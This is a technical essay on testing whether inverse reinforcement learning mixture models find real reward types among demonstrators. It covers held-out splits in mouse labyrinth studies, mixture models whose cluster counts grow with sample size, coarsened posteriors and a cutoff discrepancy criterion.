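None of these tests left out an animal. The grid had only one expert. For the labyrinth, Zhu and colleagues held out 20% of each cohort's trajectories in a single split. The 200 trajectories from ten thirsty mice average 20 per mouse, so a random split has almost no chance of holding out all of one mouse's trajectories. In the reversal task they used five folds, but fitted a model to each mouse and tested it on other data from that mouse. Each of those fits also started from a fit to all nine mice.

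The labyrinth test was easier still because the trajectories resembled each other. Ashwood et al. had selected them with a clustering algorithm that looked for similar paths across animals. Each mouse made over a hundred trips, so the 200 they kept were at most a fifth of the total. Zhu et al. used the same selection. Ke et al. and Sheng et al. avoided this selection by cutting the full recordings into 238 pieces of 500 steps. But they still held out pieces, so a test piece could come from the same mouse on the same night as training pieces.

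The way starting points were chosen also favoured extra intentions. In the grid and the labyrinth, Zhu and colleagues ran each fit from ten random starts and kept the one that did best on the test data. A single reward function has a closed-form solution and gains little from restarts, whereas a model with several intentions can converge to many different solutions. Ashwood and colleagues also tuned dynamic IRL on held-out trajectories. In both cases, a third set of data, unused until the end, would have given a less biased score.

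### Scoring a new demonstrator

To test whether clusters describe types of demonstrator, the analyst should leave out whole demonstrators. The model cannot know a newcomer's cluster in advance, so it needs some of the newcomer's behaviour to work that out. Let $x_i$ be the first part of demonstrator $i$'s data and $y_i$ the rest. Suppose the fitted clusters contain $n_k$ demonstrators each, with the Dirichlet process prior and its constant $\alpha$. Bayes' rule gives

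$$P(y_i\mid x_i)=\frac{\sum_k n_k\,P(x_i\mid r_k)\,P(y_i\mid r_k)+\alpha\int P(x_i\mid r)\,P(y_i\mid r)\,p(r)\,dr}{\sum_k n_k\,P(x_i\mid r_k)+\alpha\int P(x_i\mid r)\,p(r)\,dr}.$$

The sums cover the existing clusters. The integrals cover the possibility that the newcomer belongs to none of them, and $p(r)$ is the prior over reward functions. The analyst can estimate the integrals by drawing many reward functions from the prior and averaging. With several posterior samples of the clusters, the analyst should average the numerator and denominator separately over the samples before dividing. If the number of clusters is fixed, the cluster shares replace $n_k$ and the $\alpha$ terms disappear.

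The score for $M$ held-out demonstrators is

$$S=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\log P(y_i\mid x_i),$$

where $|y_i|$ is the number of choices in $y_i$. Everyone counts equally, however much data they supplied.

In the survey example with options A, B and C, suppose the fit contains five careful people and five careless ones, with $\alpha = 1$. For simplicity, assume a uniform prior over the choice probabilities. A newcomer picks A three times, B once and C once. The careful cluster then gets 13% of the weight, the careless cluster 81% and a new cluster 5%, so the predicted probability that the newcomer picks A next is 0.55.

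The new-cluster term matters more for an unusual newcomer. After five choices of C, a new cluster has 98% of the weight, and the model predicts another C with probability 0.74. Without the term, the model can explain those choices only as carelessness, and the probability falls to 0.19.

Models with switching intentions let a demonstrator move between clusters over time. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, applied Zhu and colleagues' method to people in public good games and estimated the probability of each intention over time. The same score works for these models with $P(y_i\mid x_i)=P(x_i,y_i)/P(x_i)$, as long as the assignments for $y_i$ never use the action being predicted.

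With only ten mice, the test is rough. Suppose the analyst leaves out one mouse at a time, and the mixture beats a single reward function by an average of 0.05 per step, with a standard deviation of 0.10 across mice. The standard error is then about 0.03, and a 95% interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.12. The recordings contain 119,000 steps, but treating them as independent would make the result look far more certain than it is.

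### Trajectories, demonstrators or layouts

Each way of splitting the data leaves some false explanations standing:

| Left out | What a good score supports | What could also produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Some trajectories | The clusters describe more behaviour by the same individuals | A separate cluster for every individual |
| Whole demonstrators | The same patterns appear in new individuals | Recurring differences in noise, patience or attention |
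| Whole layouts | The inferred rewards still predict when the task changes | Differences in temperature, which a rescaled reward reproduces in any layout |

Leaving out layouts is the hardest test because the model can't reuse its table of choice frequencies and has to plan again with the inferred rewards and the assumed γ. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) evaluates rewards this way, learning them from 100 expert trajectories and then measuring the worst loss across environments not used for learning.

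Some maze layouts help identify an agent's rewards more than others. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the experimenter chooses where to build walls in a 10×10 maze to narrow down the rewards that fit the agent's behavior. The paper suggests thinking of the agent as a mouse and the rewards as food pellets or shiny objects in its cage.

The labyrinth data can't support this test because all the thirsty mice used the same maze with the port in the same place. A new experiment could move the port or block the shortest route. But the mice would need time to learn the change, and these models don't describe learning. Ashwood and colleagues' selection happened to drop roughly the first 25 trajectories of each mouse, which was convenient for the same reason.

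### A real gain from a spurious cluster

Leaving out whole demonstrators does not show that the clusters of careful and careless people are spurious, even though everyone shares one reward function. If the two groups are the same size, the pooled probabilities of choosing A, B and C are 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10. A single reward function can at best match these probabilities exactly.

The average log loss of a model that knows the right probabilities equals their entropy,

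$$H(p)=-\sum_j p_j\log p_j.$$

The entropy is 0.44 nats (units of log-likelihood with natural logarithms) for the careful group and 1.02 for the careless group. The average is 0.73, compared with 0.82 for the pooled distribution, so knowing the cluster raises the expected log-likelihood by about 0.09 nats per choice.

The model has to infer each person's cluster, but with two equal groups this reduces the gain by at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, per person on average. Over 100 choices the mixture still gains about 8 nats per person. This gain would appear in new people however carefully the analyst split the data. It correctly indicates that people differ, but it is not evidence that they want different things.

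A model with one reward function and two temperatures gets exactly the same score as the mixture, which shows that the second reward function doesn't improve the score. This is much more informative than the fact that the mixture scores better than the pooled model.

### The comparison that matters

The mixture should therefore compete against a model with one reward function in which demonstrators have their own temperature or discount. The rival must also learn about each newcomer from $x_i$ alone. For discounts, its prediction is

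$$P(y_i\mid x_i)=\frac{\int P(x_i\mid r,\gamma)\,P(y_i\mid r,\gamma)\,p(\gamma)\,d\gamma}{\int P(x_i\mid r,\gamma)\,p(\gamma)\,d\gamma},$$

where $p(\gamma)$ is the distribution of discount factors among the fitted demonstrators. The two models should then predict behaviour in conditions where they disagree.

In the example of the near and far goals, impatience and a low reward for the far goal predict the same choices when the far goal is four steps away. If $x_i$ and $y_i$ both come from that layout, the models tie. The test can favour either explanation if $y_i$ comes from a layout with the far goal one step away and $x_i$ is long enough to identify the demonstrator's discount or cluster. The one-reward model then gains 0.61 nats per choice over the mixture if the demonstrator is impatient, and the mixture gains 1.03 over the one-reward model if the demonstrator values the far goal less.

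No layout can do this when the two clusters differ only in temperature, but then they count as having the same reward function.

The most serious alternative explanation of the thirsty mice's behavior with a single reward probably involves a missing feature. A mouse that always values water, and knows that the port stays dry for 90 seconds after a drink, would also go to the port and then leave. Zhu and colleagues' model does not record the last drink, so it could represent the two halves of that trip as "thirsty" and "tired". Ke and colleagues' reward maps partly fit this explanation. In their exploring mode, a mouse already at the port gets more reward for leaving than for staying, which they link to the 90-second rule.

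An experimenter could shorten the wait to ten seconds. A one-reward model that tracks the port would then predict that the mice will stay nearby and drink again, at least until they are no longer thirsty. The two-intention model switches between intentions with fixed probabilities, so it would predict that the mice will head for the entrance as often as before.

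## Gene expression data: cluster counts that grow with the sample

Ten mice are too few for a firm test of reward clusters, but as the sample grows, a model that describes its clusters slightly wrongly can find more and more of them. Statisticians have studied this problem most closely with gene expression data, which record how active each gene is in a cell. Biologists fit mixture models to these data to find types of cell, much as IRL researchers look for types of demonstrator. A mixture model combines several probability distributions, such as normal curves. Each distribution is called a component, and the cells that the model assigns to it form a cluster.

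### Why the number of components diverges

*Finite Mixture Models Do Not Reliably Learn the Number of Components* (Cai, Campbell and Broderick, 2020) proved that if the components have even slightly the wrong shape, the posterior probability of any particular number of components goes to 0 as the amount of data grows. The model therefore puts almost no probability on 3 components once there are enough cells, and almost none on 30 once there are more.

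Suppose the cells of one type follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal distribution. Two normal components approximate it better than one, and three better than two, but no finite number matches it exactly, so the mismatch is always detectable in a large enough sample.

Formally, a mixture with $k$ components has the density

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}p_j\,\psi_{\theta_j}(x),$$

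where $\psi_{\theta_j}$ is a component with parameters $\theta_j$, and $p_j$ is its share. The prior allows every $k$. The data are $N$ independent draws from a distribution $f_0$ that is not a finite mixture of such components. Then, with probability 1,

$$P(k\mid X_1,\dots,X_N)\to 0\ \text{ as }\ N\to\infty,\quad\text{for every finite } k.$$

The theorem has two conditions. First, the prior must give positive probability to finite mixtures arbitrarily close to $f_0$, even if no finite mixture equals it. Second, the components must be regular: similar parameters must give similar distributions, two different finite mixtures must never coincide, and a component must become arbitrarily flat or arbitrarily peaked as its parameters go to extremes. Normal components with unknown means and variances meet these three requirements.

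Cai and colleagues first use a theorem by Schwartz to show that the posterior concentrates on mixtures ever closer to $f_0$. They then show that mixtures with at most $k$ components cannot get arbitrarily close to $f_0$. If they could, some sequence of them would converge to $f_0$. If the parameters stay bounded, the limit of that sequence is itself a mixture of at most $k$ components, and $f_0$ is not one. If the parameters become extreme for a component whose weight does not shrink to 0, that component flattens out or turns into a spike, and the sequence cannot converge to $f_0$. The mixtures with at most $k$ components therefore all lie at least some fixed distance from $f_0$, so their posterior probability goes to 0.

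Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian Inference via Coarsening*, give an approximation that shows when an extra component appears. In large samples, the penalty for a component with $p$ parameters is about $\tfrac{p}{2}\log N$, as in BIC. If the component raises the average log-likelihood per observation by $\delta$, it pays for itself once

$$N\delta>\frac{p}{2}\log N.$$

With enough data, the left side exceeds the right however small $\delta$ is. In the coin example, where people with one reward function sometimes lapse, the spurious indifferent cluster has two parameters and $\delta$ is about 0.0043 per choice. The cluster should appear after about 1,740 choices, or 29 people with 60 choices each.

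### Simulated groups and mouse cells

Cai and colleagues simulated data from one or two groups, with either normal or Laplace distributions, and fitted mixtures of normal components to samples of 50 to 10,000 points. Each sample contained the next smaller one, so any change in the inferred number of components came from the added data. The posterior settled on the right number when the groups were normal, but kept shifting to higher numbers as the sample grew when they were Laplace.

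Limiting the number of components does not solve the problem. With a limit of six, the posterior for data from two Laplace groups concentrated on six. An analyst who finds as many clusters as the limit allows has learned little from the count.

The cluster count also rose when 99% of the data came from two normal groups and 1% from a Laplace distribution. The Laplace data were centred on 0 and the normal groups on 5 and 10, so a third component is a reasonable description of the contamination. Only the components after the third show the effect of assuming the wrong cluster shape.

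One real dataset contained measurements of 558 genes in each of 3,008 cells from the mouse cortex and hippocampus. The most probable number of components matched the known number of cell types when the researchers used 100 cells, then rose as they added more. Data from 203 samples of human lung tissue showed the same pattern. Someone who did not already know the number of cell types would have had no reason to stop at 100 cells. The researchers used simple components in which genes vary independently within a type. They describe the model as an illustration of the problem, not a careful account of these cells, and argue that a more complex component would only delay the growth unless its shape were exactly right.

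### Overcounting when the components are right

DPM-BIRL and its successors have another reason to find too many clusters. In *Mixture Models with a Prior on the Number of Components* (2015), Miller and Harrison describe their earlier proof that a Dirichlet process mixture typically fails to settle on the true number of components even when their shapes are correct. The prior itself produces additional clusters. For $N$ demonstrators, it gives an expected number of

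$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+i-1},$$

which grows roughly as $\alpha\log N$. With $\alpha=1$, that is 5.2 clusters for 100 demonstrators and 9.8 for 10,000. Most of the prior probability is on groupings with a few large clusters and many very small ones. When Miller and Harrison fitted 250 points from three normal groups, the typical result included tiny extra clusters.

A finite mixture with a prior on the number of components did not have this problem, and its posterior settled on three. Switching to such a model therefore removes one cause of overcounting but not the other, because Cai and colleagues proved that the count in this model diverges when the components are misspecified. They conjecture that the same holds for Dirichlet process mixtures but have not proved it.

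Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components*, tested which cause matters more in practice. They simulated 50 data sets of 10,000 points from four normal groups. The Dirichlet process mixture often found more than four clusters. However, researchers usually report one representative grouping instead of the thousands that a sampler produces. When they chose the grouping with the smallest average distance to the others, measured by variation of information, they got four clusters in all 50 data sets.

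The same summary did not correct for wrong components. One of the four groups had correlated measurements. A model that assumed no correlation covered that group with several components, so the summary usually gave seven clusters.

Chaumeny and colleagues also reanalyzed the mouse cells, using the ten most variable genes. Biologists had sorted these cells into seven types. When the components allowed correlation, eight clusters were most probable under both priors. Without correlation, the most probable number was 16 for the finite mixture and 18 for the Dirichlet process mixture, so the shape of the components mattered far more than the prior. Researchers would not have noticed the problem from the adjusted Rand index, which measures agreement with the known types, because it fell only from 0.35–0.38 to 0.33–0.35.

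They find some reassurance in the fact that the wrong model seems mostly to subdivide real clusters, which leaves the results fairly easy to interpret. This is less reassuring for reward clusters. A biologist can compare gene expression in two fragments and recognise one type of cell, but an IRL method gives each fragment its own reward function, so the fragments look like groups of people who want different things.

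### How far the theorem carries to reward functions

The theorem requires finite mixtures that approach the true distribution without reaching it. This requirement can fail when demonstrators can produce only finitely many trajectories. Suppose there are $M$ possible trajectories. A reward function gives each one a probability, and because the probabilities add to 1, we can plot them as a point in $M-1$ dimensions. A mixture is a weighted average of such points.

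By Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of points in $d$ dimensions is also a weighted average of at most $d+1$ of them. At most $M$ reward functions can therefore reproduce any mixture of reward functions, so using more than $M$ never improves the fit. The second step of the proof fails once $k$ reaches $M$, and the number of clusters need not grow without limit. For example, if everyone faces the same choice between two options ten times, only the number of times each person picks the first option matters. That number has eleven possible values, so eleven clusters are always enough.

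This limit is often too high to help. With four actions at each of 40 steps, there can be $4^{40}$ action sequences, or about $10^{24}$, so the number of clusters could keep growing throughout any realistic study. In the example of the near and far goals, if patience varies continuously, a model with a fixed γ can split demonstrators into clusters with narrower and narrower ranges of patience as the sample grows.

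The overcount can also stop growing early. In the coin example, one indifferent cluster reproduces the lapses exactly, so a third cluster would not improve the fit. The count would rise from one to two at about 29 people and stay at two as the sample grows.

Very short trajectories can make it impossible to determine the number of types, however many people are sampled. For example, if each person chooses once between left and right, a group that goes left 60% of the time and an equally large group that does so 80% of the time together produce the same data as one group at 70%. The analyst therefore needs several choices from each person.

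### Refitting on nested subsets

An analyst can look for this kind of growth by copying Cai and colleagues' design:

1. Put the demonstrators in random order and take, for example, the first 25, 50, 100 and 200. Keep all of each demonstrator's data together.
2. Fit the mixture to each subset with the same prior and settings, and run the sampler until the count stops changing.
3. Plot the number of clusters and the sizes of the smallest ones against the number of demonstrators.
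4. Repeat with other random orders, because one order may happen to put unusual demonstrators first.

Different causes tend to produce different plots:

| Cause | Number of clusters | Smallest clusters |
|---|---|---|
| A few distinct rewards | Levels off | Keep a steady share of the demonstrators |
| A rare reward type | Rises when the type appears, then levels off | Keep a steady share once they appear |
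| The Dirichlet process prior | Rises slowly | Hold very few demonstrators at any sample size |
| Continuous variation in patience, noise or reward | Keeps rising | Are often pieces of earlier, larger clusters |
| One reward, two distinct levels of noise | Levels off | Keep a steady share of the demonstrators |

Cluster sizes help distinguish a rare type from an artefact of the prior. A type that makes up 2% of the population is missing from 36% of random samples of 50 but only 2% of samples of 200. Once it appears, its cluster should grow with the sample. But under a Dirichlet process prior with $\alpha=1$, the expected number of clusters with a single member is exactly one for any number of demonstrators.

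A steady rise in the number of clusters is a reason to distrust the number of types, but it does not prove that the behavioural model is wrong, because people's rewards may vary continuously. A level plot is even less conclusive, because the first and last rows of the table are the same, and the careful and careless people in the survey example would give two stable clusters at every large sample size. The analyst still needs a sensitivity analysis or a posterior predictive check to find which assumption is responsible.

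The cluster count can also rise without adding demonstrators, because longer records for each one make small differences between them easier to detect. Repeating the test with all the demonstrators but only part of each one's data is a useful check for this effect.

### The coarsened posterior

Miller and Dunson's remedy is to stop treating the data as exact output from the model. They imagine ideal data $X$ that the model did generate, and treat the recorded data $x$ as a slightly corrupted version. The coarsened posterior is

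$$P\big(\theta \mid D(\hat p_x\,\|\,\hat p_X)<R\big),$$

where $\hat p_x$ and $\hat p_X$ are the frequencies in the two data sets and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Nobody knows the exact amount of corruption, so the tolerance $R$ has an exponential distribution with mean $1/n_{\max}$.

There is no need to simulate the ideal data, because a simple change to the likelihood gives nearly the same answer:

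$$P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid\theta)^{\zeta},\qquad \zeta=\frac{1}{1+n/n_{\max}}.$$

The formula for $\zeta$ comes from adding two variances. The probability that $R$ exceeds a divergence $D$ is $e^{-n_{\max}D}$, which for small differences has the shape of a normal curve with variance proportional to $1/n_{\max}$. Sampling variation in the ideal data adds a variance proportional to $1/n$. The total corresponds to a sample of size $1/(1/n+1/n_{\max})$, which equals $n\zeta$. With $n_{\max}=100$, a sample of 10,000 therefore counts as 99, and no sample counts as more than 100. The derivation is best justified when the data can take only finitely many values, as trajectories often do.

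The analyst chooses $n_{\max}$ by deciding how large an error to tolerate. For a choice that people make about half the time, tolerating an error of 0.02 in the frequency gives $n_{\max}=1/(2\times0.02^2)=1{,}250$. Miller and Dunson used this value to test whether a coin was fair. When the coin's true frequency of heads was 0.51, the ordinary posterior eventually rejected fairness and the coarsened one did not. At 0.56, both rejected it given enough data.

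They then fitted normal mixtures to data from two lopsided groups. As the sample grew to 10,000, the ordinary posterior used more and more components, while the coarsened posterior with $n_{\max}=100$ still favoured two. For the velocities of 4,215 galaxies, the ordinary posterior broke the three or four large groups visible in a histogram into many pieces, while the coarsened posterior recovered them with $n_{\max}$ around 100 to 500. *Robust discovery of mutational signatures using power posteriors* applies the same idea to tumours, where researchers do not know how many processes caused the mutations.

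For a reward mixture with cluster shares $w_k$, the coarsened likelihood is

$$\prod_i\Big(\sum_k w_k\,P(X_i\mid r_k)\Big)^{\zeta}.$$

The exponent applies to the whole sum, so raising the likelihood ratio in DPM-BIRL's label step to the power $\zeta$ would fit a different model. Miller and Dunson instead used a sampler without labels and capped the number of components.

In the earlier example of 99 patient walkers and one impatient walker, adding a cluster with a 1% share for the impatient one multiplies the ordinary likelihood by about 5 billion. Coarsening with $n_{\max}=20$ gives $\zeta=1/6$ and reduces the factor to about 40, which the penalty for another reward function might outweigh. But coarsening would discount the evidence equally if the hundredth walker were patient and really cared little about the far prize, so the penalty might also outweigh evidence of a real difference in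 reward.

Coarsening can also leave spurious clusters in place if the tolerance is too small. In a very large version of the coin study, $n_{\max}=5{,}000$ choices would give the indifferent cluster a gain of 21.5 against a penalty of about 8.5, so the cluster would remain. With $n_{\max}=500$, the gain would be 2.2 and the penalty 6.2, so the cluster would disappear. Dombowsky and Dunson (2023) warn in *Bayesian Clustering via Fusing of Localized Densities* that coarsened posteriors are highly sensitive to such settings, which are hard to choose objectively.

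### The accumulated cutoff discrepancy criterion

Li, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* that coarsening often works well but fails in some simple situations, and that it has no formal guarantee of finding the right number of clusters. Choosing the tolerance also requires dozens of sampling runs. Their alternative, the accumulated cutoff discrepancy criterion, sets a tolerance for each cluster instead of for the data as a whole.

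The analyst fits the mixture with $K=1,2,3,\dots$ clusters by any method. For each cluster $k$, the analyst then calculates a discrepancy $D_k$ between the data assigned to it and the distribution that the model gives it. The criterion is

$$\mathcal R^{\rho}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max(0,\,D_k-\rho).$$

Misfit up to $\rho$ costs nothing. The chosen $K$ is the one with the lowest total, or the smallest such $K$ if several tie.

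Suppose the cluster discrepancies are 0.90 with one cluster, 0.12 and 0.15 with two, and 0.03, 0.05 and 0.14 with three. If $\rho=0.20$, the total excesses over $\rho$ are 0.70, 0 and 0, so the criterion selects two clusters. If $\rho=0.05$, the totals are 0.85, 0.17 and 0.09, so it selects three. It selects two clusters whenever $\rho$ is at least 0.15 and below 0.90.

Li and colleagues recommend two ways to choose $\rho$. If similar data sets with known groups exist, the analyst can use the value that recovers those groups best. Otherwise, the analyst can plot the total against $\rho$ for each $K$ and, starting from small values of $\rho$, take the first $K$ that stays best over a wide range of $\rho$, which would be two in the example. The second method is a rule of thumb, and the researchers suspect no fully general solution exists.

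They proved that the criterion finds the true number of clusters in large samples under two conditions. The tolerance $\rho$ must equal the largest misfit of any cluster in the model with the right $K$, and every model with too few clusters must fit worse by a sufficient margin. The model doesn't have to be correct, but the analyst has to know roughly how wrong it is.

On simulated lopsided groups with two or three measurements per point, the criterion chose the wrong number of clusters in 18% of data sets. Three common methods that do not use a model's likelihood were wrong in at least 40%, including the elbow method, which stops adding clusters when another would barely reduce the spread within them.

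The next test used 12 sets of flow cytometry data, which measure properties of individual cells, with groups that experts had marked by hand. The best $\rho$ was about 1.16 for each of the first six sets, whereas the best amount of coarsening had varied drastically between them. On the other six, both methods had an average F-score of 0.91, but the new criterion took 2 hours and coarsening took 30 hours. The elbow method had a higher average, 0.95, mostly because of one data set.

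Counting cell types was harder in 80 data sets of gene expression in mice. The criterion was off by an average of 2.4 types, compared with about 3.4 for the elbow method and about 7.2 for Seurat, a widely used program for such data. It gave the wrong number in 85% of cases. The estimate also depends on the choice of discrepancy. In one comparison, the median estimate was two types too high with the Kullback–Leibler divergence and one too low with a distance based on the proportions of gene activity.

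### A discrepancy for trajectories

To use the criterion for reward clusters, the analyst has to define $D_k$ for demonstrators who faced different situations. Li and colleagues handle differing circumstances by comparing the noise inferred from the data with the noise that the model assumes. A version for trajectories could work as follows. The analyst picks a statistic $T$, such as how often a demonstrator chooses the far goal. For each demonstrator $i$ in cluster $k$, the analyst simulates many records from the cluster's reward function with the same starting states. Let $u_i$ be the fraction of simulated values below the real one, with ties broken at random. If the cluster describes its members correctly, the $u_i$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If their density is $g_k$, the discrepancy is

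$$D_k=\int_0^1 g_k(u)\log g_k(u)\,du,$$

which is 0 for an even spread and positive otherwise. Small clusters give poor estimates of $g_k$, so the analyst should check how large $D_k$ tends to be for simulated clusters of the same size.

Comparing action frequencies pooled over the whole cluster would be simpler but would hide differences between people. In the survey example, a single reward function can match the pooled choices of the careful and careless people exactly, so $D_1$ would be 0 and the criterion would always select one cluster. It would also select one cluster if half the people wanted A and half wanted C.

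The version based on individuals avoids this. With 100 choices each, the single reward function predicts that people will pick A about 69 times, with a standard deviation of 4.6. The careful people average 87 and the careless ones 51, so nearly all the $u_i$ are close to 0 or 1 and $D_1$ is large. Two clusters fit both groups well, and the criterion selects two unless $\rho$ is very high, even though everyone has the same reward function. A $\rho$ high enough to merge these groups would also merge groups with different rewards whose behaviour differed by the same amount.

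Merging overlapping clusters, as Dombowsky and Dunson propose, has the same weakness. Their method tends to merge components when the distance between them, on a scale from 0 to 1, is below a threshold that the analyst sets. For example, the Hellinger distance between the careful and careless groups is 0.31 for a single choice and 0.93 for 20 choices. With a threshold of 0.5, whether the method merges them would depend on how many choices the analyst treats as one observation, although the reward function is the same in both cases.

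When the far goal is always four steps away, neither the criterion nor coarsening can distinguish impatience from a lower reward, because both explanations give the same $D_k$ for every $K$ and the same coarsened likelihood for every $n_{\max}$.
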